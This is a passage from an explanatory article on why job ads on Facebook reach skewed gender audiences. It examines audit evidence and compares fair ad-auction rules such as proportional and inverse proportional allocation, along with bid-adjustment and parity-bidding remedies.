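Two years later, the group extended the test to France, the Netherlands, Ireland, India and South Africa. According to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023), the group specified only that viewers should be adults in the country, and asked Facebook to aim for clicks on the link. Ekklesia, a news site, reports that across the six countries men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic job ads, and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher ads. In the Netherlands, women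 made up 97% of those who saw a receptionist ad. The Curaçao Chronicle reports that the Dutch test used nine ads with gender-neutral content, all linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed.

The pattern varied by country. According to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, women were 39% of the audience for psychologist job ads in India but the majority in Europe and South Africa. Ads for pilot jobs also had a more balanced audience in South Africa. A model trained on local behaviour might produce these exceptions, whereas a fixed rule linking each job to one sex would not.

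Global Witness's tests have fewer controls than the academic ones. The jobs need different qualifications, and the group ran its French and Dutch ads over separate two-day periods between February and April, so the competition may have changed from one ad to the next. Ordinary changes in who is online could hardly explain why one ad's audience was 96% men and another's was 95% women, but they could matter more for the smaller gaps. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights still accepted the tests as grounds to presume indirect discrimination, according to Prakken d'Oliveira, the complainants' law firm.

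### Predictions or the auction?

All these tests record only who saw an ad, so they measure the combined effect of the platform's predictions, its automatic bidding and the highest-bid-wins rule.

There is strong evidence that predictions play a large part on Facebook. The invisible images still changed the audience. Sapiezynski told AlgorithmWatch that an ad's mix of men and women changes little over its lifetime, which suggests that Facebook decides who will be interested before the ad has collected many clicks. This is consistent with Meta's own account, as Berty Bannor, a lawyer for one of the Dutch complainants, recalls it in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (October 2026). She says Meta acknowledged at a hearing that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender.

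LinkedIn also runs an auction that takes predicted relevance into account, but ads for the same pairs of jobs showed no clear skew there. An auction evidently doesn't produce gaps like Facebook's unless relevance scores differ between men and women or rivals bid very differently for the two groups.

These tests don't show that the predictions were wrong. *Into the Unknown* notes that if groups respond to an ad at different rates, even a perfectly accurate model will produce skewed delivery, and forcing equal delivery will make the ads perform worse. The tests also don't show how large the difference in predictions was, because a small difference and a large one can lead to the same audience in the auction.

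Suppose equal numbers of men and women are online, and a job ad reaches an audience that is 84% men. The highest rival bid averages $1.00 for both men and women and follows a bell curve, as in the earlier example of an employer and a retailer. The difference in scores needed to produce this audience depends on how much the rival bids vary.

| Standard deviation of rival bids | Job ad's score for men | Job ad's score for women | Score for men is higher by |
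|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $1.02 | $0.98 | 4% |
| $0.10 | $1.10 | $0.90 | 22% |
| $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.50 | about 200% |

In the first row, Facebook's models give men and women almost equal scores, and the highest-bid-wins rule creates nearly all of the skew. In the last row, the models score men three times as high as women, and most of the skew would remain under a different auction rule. If the platform showed each ad with probability proportional to its score, the audience would be about half men in the first row but still more than 60% men in the last. Someone who knows only that 84% of the viewers were men can't tell which row applies.

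#### When one ad scores lower for everyone

Running paired ads controls for competition less completely than auditors sometimes claim. Both ads face the same rival bids, but one may be less likely to beat them. An ad that the platform expects to perform poorly with everybody will lose more of the expensive auctions, just as an ad with a small budget does.

In the earlier example of crowding out, where rivals bid 20% more for women, an ad that scores $4 for everyone gets an audience that is 56% men, and an ad that scores $2 for everyone gets one that is 60% men. A paired test would show a 4-point gap, even though neither ad's score depends on the viewer's sex. Automatic bidding may reduce this gap by raising the bid of an ad that is underspending, but the auditor can't check whether it does.

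The budget test gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. When Ali and colleagues multiplied one ad's daily budget by 50, the share of men in its audience changed by a little over 10 percentage points. An effect of that size can't explain why one job ad reached 90% men and another 85% women, but it could account for part of the 2-to-7-point gaps between the neutral college ads. However, in five of the six neutral tests, the two colleges' ads reached similar numbers of people (within 10%) on the same budget, so their overall scores were probably close.

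The budget test is also the best evidence in these audits that the auction itself affects skew, since the content stayed the same while the bids changed. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the winner-takes-all step, because an ad with a larger budget would win a larger share of the expensive impressions under almost any auction, even one that didn't give the whole slot to the ad with the top score.

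### What platform data would settle it

Imana and colleagues point out in their 2024 audit that outside auditors receive only summary reports of who saw an ad, without the scores behind them. To separate the effect of predictions from that of the auction, a platform could take a random sample of the auctions a job ad entered, including those it lost. For each auction, researchers would need the ad's bid, estimated action rate and quality score, the highest rival's total value, the winner, and the viewer's sex or race where the platform knows or can estimate it.

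The average estimated action rates for men and women would show how far the predictions differed. The margins between the top two ads would show how many auctions were close enough for a small difference to decide them. Researchers could then recalculate the winners after giving the ad the same score for men and women, and any remaining skew would come from rival bids. To estimate how much the highest-bid-wins rule adds to the skew, they could keep the real scores but replace the rule with one that responds gradually to score differences.

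Such a recalculation assumes that everyone's bids stay the same, but pacing software would adjust them if the rule changed. An experiment on live traffic would be more reliable. The platform could randomly split an ad's audience into three groups, using its normal predictions for the first, equal predictions for men and women for the second, and a different auction rule for the third.

Click rates from normal delivery cover only people who saw the ad, so they aren't enough to judge whether the platform's predictions were accurate. *Discrimination through optimization* suggests delivering some ads to a random sample of the target audience as a possible remedy for skew. This would also measure how often men and women click when the platform's predictions haven't selected them.

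Privacy is a constraint because a person's scores could reveal what they have browsed or bought. In their 2021 audit, Imana and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds a controlled amount of random noise to published figures so that they reveal very little about any one person. This suits researchers, who need averages and margins over thousands of auctions rather than any individual's scores.

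## Which auction rules keep small differences small, and what do they cost?

A platform can keep a one-cent difference in bids from deciding which ad wins by choosing the winner at random, with odds that rise gradually with each ad's value. Two people whom advertisers value almost equally then have almost the same chance of seeing each ad. But the slot sometimes goes to an ad worth less than the best one, and the value lost depends on how the platform sets the odds.

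### Proportional allocation

The simplest rule of this kind is proportional allocation, which Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan proposed for ads. An ad's probability of appearing is its value divided by the total value of all k competing ads:

aᵢ = vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ).

Suppose three ads compete for a slot in Alice's feed. Showing her an ad for a nursing job is worth $1.00 to a hospital, an ad for a warehouse job is worth $0.95 to a logistics company, and an ad for shoes is worth $0.40 to a shop. The values total $2.35, so Alice sees the nursing ad with probability 1.00/2.35 = 42.6%, the warehouse ad with probability 40.4%, and the shoe ad with probability 17.0%.

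For Bob, the hospital's and the logistics company's values are swapped. His chance of seeing the nursing ad is 40.4%, about 2 percentage points lower than Alice's. Under the highest-bid-wins rule, Alice would always see the nursing ad and Bob never would.

Alice and Bob will still often see different ads on a single visit, because each visit is a separate draw. The rule makes their chances of seeing each ad similar, so they see a similar mix of ads over many visits.

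In this example, proportional allocation keeps 87.8% of the maximum social welfare, mostly because the shoe ad takes a sixth of the impressions. A platform can reduce the loss by making each ad's chance of being shown proportional to a power of its value. If it squares the values, the nursing ad gets 48.5% of Alice's impressions and the shoe ad 7.8%, and welfare rises to 93.2% of the maximum. But the gap between Alice's and Bob's chances of seeing the nursing ad grows to 4.7 percentage points. As the power increases, the rule approaches highest-bid-wins.

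The loss can be much larger when many ads compete. If one ad is worth $1.00 and 100 others are worth $0.10 each, the total is $11.00, so the best ad appears only 9% of the time and the auction achieves 18% of the maximum welfare. Chawla and Jagadeesan note that any rule of this type has the same weakness, whichever function of the values it uses. Every ad gets some probability, and with enough weak ads these small probabilities add up to most of the total.

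### Inverse proportional allocation

Chawla and Jagadeesan's alternative, inverse proportional allocation, works in the opposite direction. It starts by giving every ad a probability of 100%, which is impossible with one slot, and then reduces all the probabilities together until they add up to 100%. Ads with lower values lose probability faster. The speed for an ad worth v is g(v) = v^(−ℓ), where ℓ is a positive number that the platform chooses. After t units of time, the ad has probability

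max(0, 1 − t·v^(−ℓ)).

With Alice's three ads and ℓ = 1, the calculation goes as follows.

1. Each ad starts at 100%, for a total of 300%.
2. The nursing ad loses probability at speed 1/1.00 = 1, the warehouse ad at 1/0.95 = 1.05 and the shoe ad at 1/0.40 = 2.5.
3. At t = 0.4, the shoe ad reaches zero and stays there. The nursing ad has 60% left and the warehouse ad 57.9%, so the total is still too high.
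4. At t = 0.487, the two job ads add up to 100%, with 51.3% for the nursing ad and 48.7% for the warehouse ad.

A computer can skip the gradual reduction. If m ads remain, they must lose m − 1 between them, so each ends with

aᵢ = 1 − (m − 1)·vᵢ^(−ℓ) / Σⱼ vⱼ^(−ℓ),

where the sum covers the ads that remain. If this gives the lowest-value ad a negative probability, the software removes that ad and repeats the calculation. With all three ads included, the shoe ad would lose 110%, so it has to go.

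| Rule | Nursing ad (Alice) | Warehouse ad (Alice) | Shoe ad (Alice) | Share of maximum welfare | Alice–Bob gap for the nursing ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-bid-wins | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Proportional | 42.6% | 40.4% | 17.0% | 87.8% | 2.1 points |
| Proportional to squares | 48.5% | 43.8% | 7.8% | 93.2% | 4.7 points |
| Inverse proportional, ℓ = 1 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | 97.6% | 2.6 points |

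With only two ads left, the inverse rule gives the same odds as the proportional rule with power ℓ. Its advantage here comes entirely from removing the shoe ad.

Chawla and Jagadeesan use powers for g so that the allocation stays the same if every value doubles, or if the platform switches from dollars to yen. Under mild conditions, only powers have this property. When ℓ is close to 0, every ad gets nearly the same probability, and when ℓ is very large, the rule becomes highest-bid-wins.

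The difference between the two rules is clearest when many ads compete. The next table shows the share of maximum welfare each rule achieves when one ad is worth $1.00 and each of its rivals is worth $0.10.

| Number of rivals | Proportional | Proportional to squares | Inverse proportional, ℓ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 92% | 91% |
| 100 | 18% | 55% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 18% | 91% |

The column for squares is the fairest comparison, because that rule meets the same stability limit as the inverse rule with ℓ = 1.

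### Why similar people get similar chances

Value stability, as explained earlier, limits how much two people's chances of seeing an ad can differ when no advertiser's values for them differ by more than a factor λ. Chawla and Jagadeesan prove that the inverse rule satisfies the limit

f(λ) = 1 − λ^(−2ℓ)

for any number of ads. Each job advertiser's values for Alice and Bob differ by about 5%, so with ℓ = 1 their chances of seeing any ad can differ by at most 9.75 points. The actual gap is 2.6.

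The proof is short when there are only two ads. Write r for the second ad's value divided by the first ad's value, for Alice. Her chance of seeing the first ad is then 1/(1 + r^ℓ). Bob's values can each differ from hers by a factor of up to λ. His chance of seeing the first ad is lowest if its value for him is λ times lower and the second ad's value is λ times higher, which multiplies r by λ². The gap between them is

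1/(1 + r^ℓ) − 1/(1 + λ^(2ℓ)·r^ℓ).

This is small when r is very small or very large, because one ad then dominates for both people. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gap is largest at r = 1/λ, where each person's stronger ad is ahead by the same factor λ. The gap there is

1/(1 + λ^(−ℓ)) − 1/(1 + λ^ℓ) = (λ^ℓ − 1)/(λ^ℓ + 1).

Replacing the denominator with the smaller number λ^ℓ can only increase the fraction, so the gap is at most 1 − λ^(−ℓ). That is no more than the limit of 1 − λ^(−2ℓ), which completes the proof for two ads. In the original Alice and Bob example, with values of $1.01 and $1.00, the gap is about half a percentage point instead of 100 points.

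With three or more ads, the same change in values can also remove some ads or bring others back. To handle this, Chawla and Jagadeesan compare the two people as if the same set of ads had remained for both, and allow negative probabilities. They then show that the real gap is no larger than the limit for that artificial case.

No lower limit would hold for every number of ads. Suppose 101 advertisers all value Alice at $1.10. One of them values Bob at $1.21 and the other 100 value him at $1.00, so no advertiser's values for the two differ by more than 10%. With ℓ = 1, the advertiser who values Bob at $1.21 has a 1% chance of showing its ad to Alice and an 18% chance of showing it to Bob. This 17-point gap is just under the formula's limit of 17.4 points.

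### How much value the inverse rule can lose

Chawla and Jagadeesan also prove that the inverse rule always keeps at least

1 − (1/(ℓ + 1))·(ℓ/(ℓ + 1))^ℓ

of the maximum welfare, however many ads compete. To see why, scale the values so that the best ad is worth 1. When the reduction stops at time t, the best ad has lost exactly t. Let x be the lowest value among the ads that still have some probability. That ad has lost t·x^(−ℓ), which can't be more than 1, so t is at most x^ℓ.

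The best ad therefore wins with probability at least 1 − x^ℓ, and otherwise an ad worth at least x wins. Welfare is at least 1 − x^ℓ + x^(ℓ+1), and this bound is lowest when x = ℓ/(ℓ + 1). For ℓ = 1, the worst case is one ad competing with many ads worth half as much, where the rule achieves three quarters of the maximum welfare.

| ℓ | Largest gap when values differ by 1% | Largest gap when values differ by 10% | Guaranteed share of maximum welfare |
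|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 points | 1.9 points | 28% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 point | 9.1 points | 62% |
| 1 | 2.0 points | 17.4 points | 75% |
| 2.5 | 4.9 points | 37.9 points | 88% |
| 5 | 9.5 points | 61.4 points | 93% |

Proportional allocation can offer a similar guarantee only for a fixed number of ads. To guarantee 90% of welfare with 101 ads, it needs a power of about 25, which lets a 1% difference in values produce a gap of 12 percentage points. The inverse rule needs an ℓ of about 3.2, which limits that gap to 6 points. The same ℓ works for a million ads.

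#### Could another rule do better?

A rule that has to meet the same stability limit without knowing in advance which bids are likely can do only slightly better. To show this, Chawla and Jagadeesan start with k ads that are all worth the same, so at least one must have a probability of 1/k or less. They then multiply that ad's value by λ and divide all the others by λ. The ad is now worth λ² times as much as any rival, but the stability limit prevents its probability from rising above 1/k + f(λ), and the rest of the probability has to go to the weaker ads.

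Choosing the most damaging λ shows that no such rule can guarantee more than the inverse rule's share of welfare plus 1/k, which is negligible when there are many ads. (Theorem 16 in the paper prints a minus sign before 1/k, but the paper's introduction and proof both give a plus.)

Even with this result, a platform could lose less on average by designing its rule around common patterns of bids, and Meta and Google have years of bidding data to draw on. Chawla and Jagadeesan avoid such designs, partly because the data may include sensitive information and partly because they want the fairness guarantee to hold even for unexpected bids.

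A regulator might also want a limit that stays below 100%, so that no one is completely excluded from an ad even when values differ greatly. To achieve this, Chawla and Jagadeesan use the inverse rule with probability c and otherwise pick an ad uniformly at random. No gap can then exceed c, but the welfare guarantee is also multiplied by c. With ℓ = 1 and a cap of 50 points, the guarantee falls to 37.5%.

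### Results on Yahoo's bids

Chawla and Jagadeesan tested the inverse rule on the same 2002–2003 Yahoo bids for which highest-bid-wins had often produced completely different winners for two similar keywords. They grouped pairs of keywords by how similar their bids were, then calculated the 90th percentile of the difference in allocation within each group. For July, this figure was close to zero for the most similar pairs and at most 15 percentage points for every group and every ℓ they tested, even when some bids differed by nearly a factor of two.

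The rule kept over 98% of the maximum welfare with ℓ = 2.5, where the guarantee is 88%, and over 92% with ℓ = 0.1, where the guarantee is 28%. The guarantees assume an unfavorable case with one strong ad and many weaker ones.

At ℓ = 0.1, the rule hardly distinguishes between the ads it keeps, so bids of $1.00 and $0.50 would have a 52% and a 48% chance of winning. With odds this even, the rule could keep 92% of welfare only if the bids on each keyword were usually close together, which fits the bidding wars in Yahoo's market at the time. A low ℓ would lose much more welfare in a market where the best ad is often worth several times as much as the next one.

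To compare the inverse rule with proportional allocation, Chawla and Jagadeesan looked for settings that produced similar gaps on these data. The closest match for a given ℓ was a proportional rule with power 4ℓ/3 (the paper's introduction says 3ℓ/4). In this rough match, one rule's gaps were between 0.6 and 1.35 times the other's. The inverse rule kept more welfare overall, and its advantage grew with the number of advertisers.

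Proportional allocation did better only with two advertisers. This follows from the settings. With two ads, the inverse rule is the same as a proportional rule with power ℓ, but proportional allocation used a power of 4ℓ/3, which favours the higher bid more.

### What advertisers pay and what the platform earns

Under both rules, raising an ad's value never lowers its probability of appearing, so the payment formula given earlier makes them truthful. Chawla and Jagadeesan worked out the payments for the inverse rule with ℓ = 1. For two ads, the first advertiser's expected payment per auction is

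p₁ = v₂·ln(1 + v₁/v₂) − v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂).

With more ads, calculating the payment requires tracking how the advertiser's probability of appearing changes as its bid rises from zero. In Alice's auction, the nursing ad has no chance of appearing if it bids less than about 28 cents. Its probability then rises along one curve until the shoe ad drops out at 69 cents, and along another curve after that. Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg showed that the number of separate pieces in this calculation is at most the number of ads multiplied by the number of slots, so software can compute the payments efficiently.

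Revenue can fall much more than welfare. In Alice's auction, the hospital would pay an average of 27 cents per auction and the logistics company 25 cents, for a total of about 51 cents. That is 46% less than the 95 cents the platform would earn under a second-price rule, while welfare falls by 2.4%. The hospital no longer has to beat 95 cents to win any impressions, since a bid of 69 cents would still win 42% of them.

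Revenue can also rise. With one ad at $1.00 and 100 rivals at $0.10, a second-price auction earns $0.10, while the inverse rule earns about $0.24. The strongest advertiser wins a second-price auction with any bid above $0.10, but under the inverse rule it has to bid more to win more impressions, and it pays for them. The Justice Department relied on a similar incentive when it argued that Google's swaps between close ads raised revenue.

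*ProportionNet* (2020) trained neural networks to design auctions that earn as much as possible while meeting total-variation fairness, the stricter condition that limits gaps across whole sets of ads. Stronger fairness requirements lowered expected revenue. The training bids were artificial and came from a known distribution, so the size of the loss on a real platform is uncertain.

A simpler alternative to the inverse rule with ℓ = 1 is a raffle. Each advertiser buys as many tickets as it likes, pays for all of them whether it wins or loses, and appears with probability equal to its share of the tickets. If the advertisers know one another's values and each responds optimally to the others, their probabilities exactly match those of the inverse rule. Advertisers might dislike paying for impressions they don't get, but the platform would not need to compute any of the integrals.

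### Several slots and different click rates

Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg extended both rules to pages with several ad slots. For two slots, the inverse rule again starts every ad at 100% but stops when the total falls to 200%. The result is each ad's chance of appearing somewhere on the page. Subtracting the ad's probability under the one-slot rule gives its chance of appearing in the second slot.

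| Ad | Alice's value | First slot | Second slot | Either slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing job | $1.00 | 51.3% | 26.8% | 78.0% |
| Warehouse job | $0.95 | 48.7% | 28.2% | 76.9% |
| Shoes | $0.40 | 0% | 45.1% | 45.1% |

The platform can always draw ads at random to match such a table without showing the same ad twice. The shoe ad gets a large share of the second slot because one of the two job ads is already in the first. If ads in the second slot get half as many clicks, the whole page achieves 90% of the maximum welfare.

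With several slots, the guaranteed share of welfare is the same as with one. The stability limit is also the same for an ad's chance of appearing in a given slot or any higher one, but it is twice as large for the ad's chance of appearing in one particular slot. Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg accept the larger limit because differences between slots can cancel out. Someone who sees a job ad less often in the first slot but more often in the second has lost less than someone who sees it less often in both.

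These limits apply to people with similar effective values. When only their values per click are similar, Chawla, Rezvan and Sauerberg offer the weaker guarantee mentioned earlier, which favours each person on the ads they are relatively more likely to click.

The word "relatively" matters, as a version of the paper's example shows. Advertiser A values a click from either Alice or Bob at $1, and advertiser B values one at $10. Both people always click on A's ad, but Alice clicks on B's ad 1% of the time and Bob 20%. An impression for B is therefore worth 10 cents with Alice and $2 with Bob. With ℓ = 1, Alice sees A's ad 91% of the time, but Bob sees it only 33% of the time, although he is five times as likely to click on it as on B's. The rule still satisfies the guarantee because Bob likes B's ad more than Alice does.

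### Small gaps across many ads

The inverse rule's main fairness weakness, as mentioned earlier, is that small gaps can add up across ads. Suppose ads for ten well-paid jobs and ten badly paid jobs compete for one slot. The employers with well-paid jobs value Bob at $1.00 and Alice at $0.90, and the others value Alice at $1.00 and Bob at $0.90. With ℓ = 1, the rule removes all the ads at $0.90, so Bob sees only well-paid jobs and Alice sees only badly paid ones.

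Value stability holds because no ad has a gap of more than 10 points and the limit for these values is 19. But for the well-paid jobs as a group, the inverse rule is no better than highest-bid-wins. With 200 ads instead of 20, a difference of about 1% in values would produce the same result.

Proportional allocation avoids this problem. It would show Bob an ad for a well-paid job 52.6% of the time and Alice 47.4%. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan proved that, if the bids are fair enough, it satisfies total-variation fairness, which protects sets of ads. A platform has to choose between that protection and keeping welfare high when many ads compete.

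A better-designed rule can't fully remove this conflict. Chawla and Jagadeesan show that with many ads, no rule that protects every set, treats all advertisers alike and doesn't know the bids in advance can guarantee more than 2ℓ/(2ℓ + 1) of the maximum welfare. At ℓ = 1, this limit is 67%, compared with 75% for the inverse rule. At ℓ = 0.1, it is 17%, compared with 28%.

#### Subset fairness

Subset fairness, the compromise mentioned earlier, requires a list of protected sets, which Chawla and Jagadeesan imagine a trusted authority would write. One set might contain all the jobs in one pay bracket. The platform groups ads that belong to the same listed sets into a type. It treats each type as a single advertiser with the value of its best ad, divides the slot between the types, and then divides each type's share between its ads.

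In the example, the list would contain the well-paid jobs and the badly paid jobs. Bob would see a well-paid job 52.6% of the time and Alice 47.4%, the same as under proportional allocation. The stability limit for a single ad doubles, because small differences can arise at both steps. The welfare guarantee at ℓ = 1 falls from 75% to 56%.

A longer list of protected sets lowers the guarantee when the sets overlap. Suppose the authority sorts jobs by three pay levels and three sectors, which makes nine types, and protects each sector and each pay level. Each protected set covers three types, and the guarantee falls to about 19%. These are worst-case figures, and nobody has tested subset fairness on real bids.

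#### Copies of the same ad

A rule under which more ads win more impressions might also tempt advertisers to enter the same ad repeatedly. If the nursing and warehouse ads were the only competitors, the logistics company could raise its share of Alice's impressions from 49% to 87% by entering its ad ten times. But its ads would then compete with one another and push up its payments, cutting its expected profit per auction from 28 cents to 4. Only an advertiser that cared more about reach than profit would do this.

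Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan considered a different trick, in which an advertiser splits one bid between several ads. Under proportional allocation with a power of 1 or more, splitting the bid never increases the advertiser's total probability of winning.

### Advertisers who don't bid

Value stability compares people who receive bids from the same advertisers, but in practice an advertiser may have run out of money or may target only some people. Suppose the hospital values Alice and Bob at $1.00 each and the logistics company values them at $0.95 each, but a retailer bids $1.00 on Bob and nothing on Alice. With ℓ = 1, Alice sees the nursing ad 51% of the time and Bob sees it 34% of the time. The theorem doesn't limit this gap, because the retailer's missing bid counts as a value of zero, which makes Alice and Bob as different as possible.

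In the Yahoo test, the gaps stayed small despite some missing bids, but the test compared only keywords that shared most of their bidders. It didn't cover the case that matters most for job ads, where a whole category of advertisers, such as toy shops, bids on one person and not on another.

Budgets cause less trouble when software spreads spending over the day. A pacing multiplier changes all of an advertiser's bids by the same factor, so its bids for two people online at the same moment stay in the same ratio. But if Alice is online in the morning and Bob in the evening, the multipliers may have changed in between. The inverse rule would prevent the extreme split in the earlier pacing example, where an employer with a limited budget reached every man and no women. With the retailer bidding $0.98 for men and $1.02 for women, the employer's chances of reaching a man and a woman would differ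 by about a percentage point at any bid near $1.00. Chawla and Jagadeesan leave auctions with budgets to future work.

### Unfair bids

Both rules pass on any unfairness already in the bids. Suppose a platform predicts that women are half as likely as men to apply for a job, so the employer's bid is $1.00 for a man and $0.50 for a woman, and a rival bids $0.75 for each. Under highest-bid-wins, the job ad reaches every man and no women. The inverse rule with ℓ = 1 shows it to men 57% of the time and to women 40%. This is a large improvement, but about 59% of the ad's impressions still go to men, and the rule cannot correct a wrong prediction.

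A stricter auction rule can't make up for very unequal bids without a heavy loss of welfare. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan consider a case in which each advertiser has one favourite person and bids much less on everyone else. Suppose there are ten advertisers and ten people, every two people are 0.1 apart, and advertisers bid $1.00 on their favourites and one cent on others. No individually fair rule can then achieve more than 20% of the maximum welfare. This is why they require the bids themselves to be fair.

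They leave open how to encourage and enforce fair bidding, but suggest fining advertisers that bid unfairly or limiting their access to the platform. Such penalties make little sense when the platform itself places the bids, as Meta usually does.

### Newer designs and adoption

Neither rule appears in Meta's or Google's public descriptions of their auctions. The most similar practice on a large platform is Google's swapping of close ads. Chawla, Ilvento and Jagadeesan say they aimed to understand how fairness affects a platform's results rather than to propose a definition for practical use.

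Gradual allocation may come into use in chatbot ads for other reasons. *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) chooses the ads for a chatbot's answer at random, with probabilities that differ by advertiser. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains a language model to work ads into its answers based on the bids. In a test, its designers raised one ad's bid from 1 to 100 and sampled 200 answers at each bid. Simulated clicks on the ad rose gradually instead of jumping when it overtook a rival. Neither design aims to treat similar users alike, and a gradual response to one advertiser's bid doesn't guarantee that similar users will be treated alike.

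*Online advertisement allocation under customer choices and algorithmic fairness* (Li and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the value of showing an ad according to how evenly clicks are spread across ads and types of customer. *Optimal Traffic Allocation for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2025) addresses fairness between advertisers, so its method could give two companies equal exposure while showing one company's ads only to men.

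*Equity by Design in Task Allocation* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most similar recent design, an auction in which workers bid for tasks. The auction first chooses a group of workers, using probabilities learned over time, and then picks a worker from that group at random, with better odds for lower bids. The first step brings the groups' shares close to a target, and the second keeps the chances of similar workers in the same group similar. In experiments, the auction greatly reduced disparities for a modest increase in cost. Unlike the proportional and inverse proportional rules, an ad auction built this way would require data on which group each viewer belongs to.

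## Can group targets or adjusted bids correct the existing auction?

A platform can keep the highest-bid-wins rule and adjust the bids, as Meta's Variance Reduction System does. If an employer narrowly loses most of its auctions to reach women, adding a few cents to each of those bids will win it many more. Researchers have also worked out how an advertiser could correct its own bids without the platform's help.

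### Adjustments by the platform

In the auction that Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, designed, the platform limits how uneven each ad's audience can be. Write qᵢⱼ for the probability that the next visitor belongs to group j and sees advertiser i's ad. With m groups, the limits are

ℓᵢⱼ ≤ qᵢⱼ / (qᵢ₁ + qᵢ₂ + … + qᵢₘ) ≤ uᵢⱼ.

The fraction is group j's share of the ad's impressions. If ℓ is 0.5 for both men and women, the impressions must be split evenly. If ℓ is 0.4 for both, women's share can be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The platform can set limits for job ads and none for perfume ads.

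Among all truthful auctions that meet the limits, Celis and colleagues looked for the one that earns the platform the most. Without limits, the economist Roger Myerson had already solved this problem. The platform converts each bid v into a "virtual value",

φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v),

and gives the slot to the highest one. F(v) is the probability that the advertiser values someone in that group at less than v, and f is the matching density. The subtracted term allows for the profit the advertiser keeps because the platform doesn't know its true value.

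Celis and colleagues prove that the limits add only a fixed shift, αᵢⱼ, for each advertiser and group. The ad with the largest φ + α wins. A higher bid still never lowers an ad's chance of appearing, so the auction remains truthful. The proof assumes that bids vary continuously. If a retailer bid exactly $1.02 for every woman, an employer's ad would reach no women with an adjusted bid below $1.02 and all of them with one above it. Only a random tie-break at $1.02 could produce an even split.

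The best shifts are hard to find because revenue varies irregularly with them, but it varies more smoothly with the ads' audiences. If a platform tosses a coin to choose between two auction rules, it gets the average of their audiences and the average of their revenues, so the best rule for those average audiences must earn at least that average revenue. The algorithm therefore searches over audiences and, at each step, computes the shifts that would produce them.

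Celis and colleagues tested the method on the same Yahoo bids that Chawla and Jagadeesan later used, with two keywords standing in for two groups of people. Of the 14,380 keyword pairs that shared at least two advertisers, they kept the 3,282 whose audiences were most uneven. Even when every advertiser had to get half its impressions from each keyword, the platform lost less than 5% of its revenue on average. Advertisers' shares of all impressions hardly changed. Sets of up to six keywords gave similar results.

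These costs were probably low in part because Celis and colleagues removed advertisers that won less than 5% of a keyword's auctions. In a real ad market, the same step would remove an employer that almost never reached women, whose delivery would cost the most to correct. Celis and colleagues also explain that shifts disturb an auction least when an advertiser's average bids for the two groups are similar.

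The platform has to know each visitor's group and how every advertiser's bids vary within each group. The method also does not account for campaigns that start and stop at different times.

### Adjustments by the advertiser

In *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, Nasr and Tschantz (2019) kept the existing auction and studied how an employer should bid to reach men and women equally. Under their strictest rule, K-parity, the numbers of impressions for men and women may not differ by more than K after any auction. A looser rule, based on the four-fifths rule in US employment regulations, compares the fractions of available impressions that the employer wins for each sex.

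Under K-parity, winning one impression affects which others the employer can buy. Suppose it values every impression at 20, rivals bid about 21 for women and 5 for men, and K is 1. The next three visitors are a woman, then two men. If the employer bids 20 each time, it loses the woman, wins the first man at a profit of 15, and has to skip the second man. If it bids 22 for the woman, it pays 21 and loses 1, but it can then win both men, for a total profit of 29 instead of 15.

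The best bid is therefore

value of this impression + δ × (expected future profit after winning − expected future profit after losing),

where δ is the probability that the campaign continues to another auction. The result can also be lower than the impression's value. An employer that expects to see only men can win just one of them, so it should bid low at first in the hope of a bargain.

In simulations, the employer paid for this kind of correction, and its costs rose as women became rarer. Rivals took most of the few impressions of women available, and the parity rule then stopped the employer from bidding for men. The exchange running the auction usually earned the same or more, and in the worst case lost 0.7%.

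Nasr and Tschantz's strategy also requires knowing each viewer's sex before bidding. Some ad exchanges supply enough data for this, but Meta places the bids itself and has removed sex from the targeting options for job ads. Setting equal budgets for men and women doesn't produce parity, because the same money buys fewer impressions for the more expensive group. Nasr and Tschantz suggest that platforms could offer their strategy as an option. *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns* also describes automated bidding as a natural way to reach parity, if bids can differ between groups.

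The platform can't identify which group some viewers belong to. *Into the Unknown* leaves people of unknown sex out of its measure of skew because the agency running the campaign had a target only for men and women. An ad could meet such a target without reaching anyone whose sex Google hadn't inferred.

### Equal results

Groups that see an ad equally often may still respond at different rates. In *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) therefore aimed to balance who responded. They ran Facebook ads for votes in Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, in which residents choose local projects for the city to fund. They wanted the voters to match each city's adult population by race and age, and used a survey after the vote to find out whom each campaign had brought in.

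African Americans make up 37% of Durham's population, but only 21% of the voters who came from a campaign targeting people whom Facebook associated with African American culture. A campaign aimed at everyone produced more African American votes per dollar. When Gelauff and colleagues instead uploaded a list of African Americans from the state's voter register, the African American share of voters from the campaign rose to 69%.

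In Greensboro, votes per dollar differed by more than a factor of six between a list of African American voters and a list of other voters. If the city had spent equally on the two lists, it would have received very unequal numbers of votes from them.

Gelauff and colleagues then simulated balancing race, age and sex together across 12 groups in Greensboro. They combined the groups into a few campaigns because small campaigns cost more per vote. With four campaigns, 11 of the 12 groups could reach their full share of the vote at an average of $34 per vote. At $25 per vote, all 12 could reach at least 70% of their share.

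The advertiser also pays these costs and needs a list with each person's race, age and sex. An employer may not be allowed to run separate campaigns for men and women, as was the case for the STEM careers website.

### What a few cents can repair

In the earlier example where a retailer bids about 4 cents more for women, an employer that bids $1.00 for everyone reaches 84% of men and 16% of women. If the employer raises its bids for women by 4 cents, it reaches 84% of women as well.

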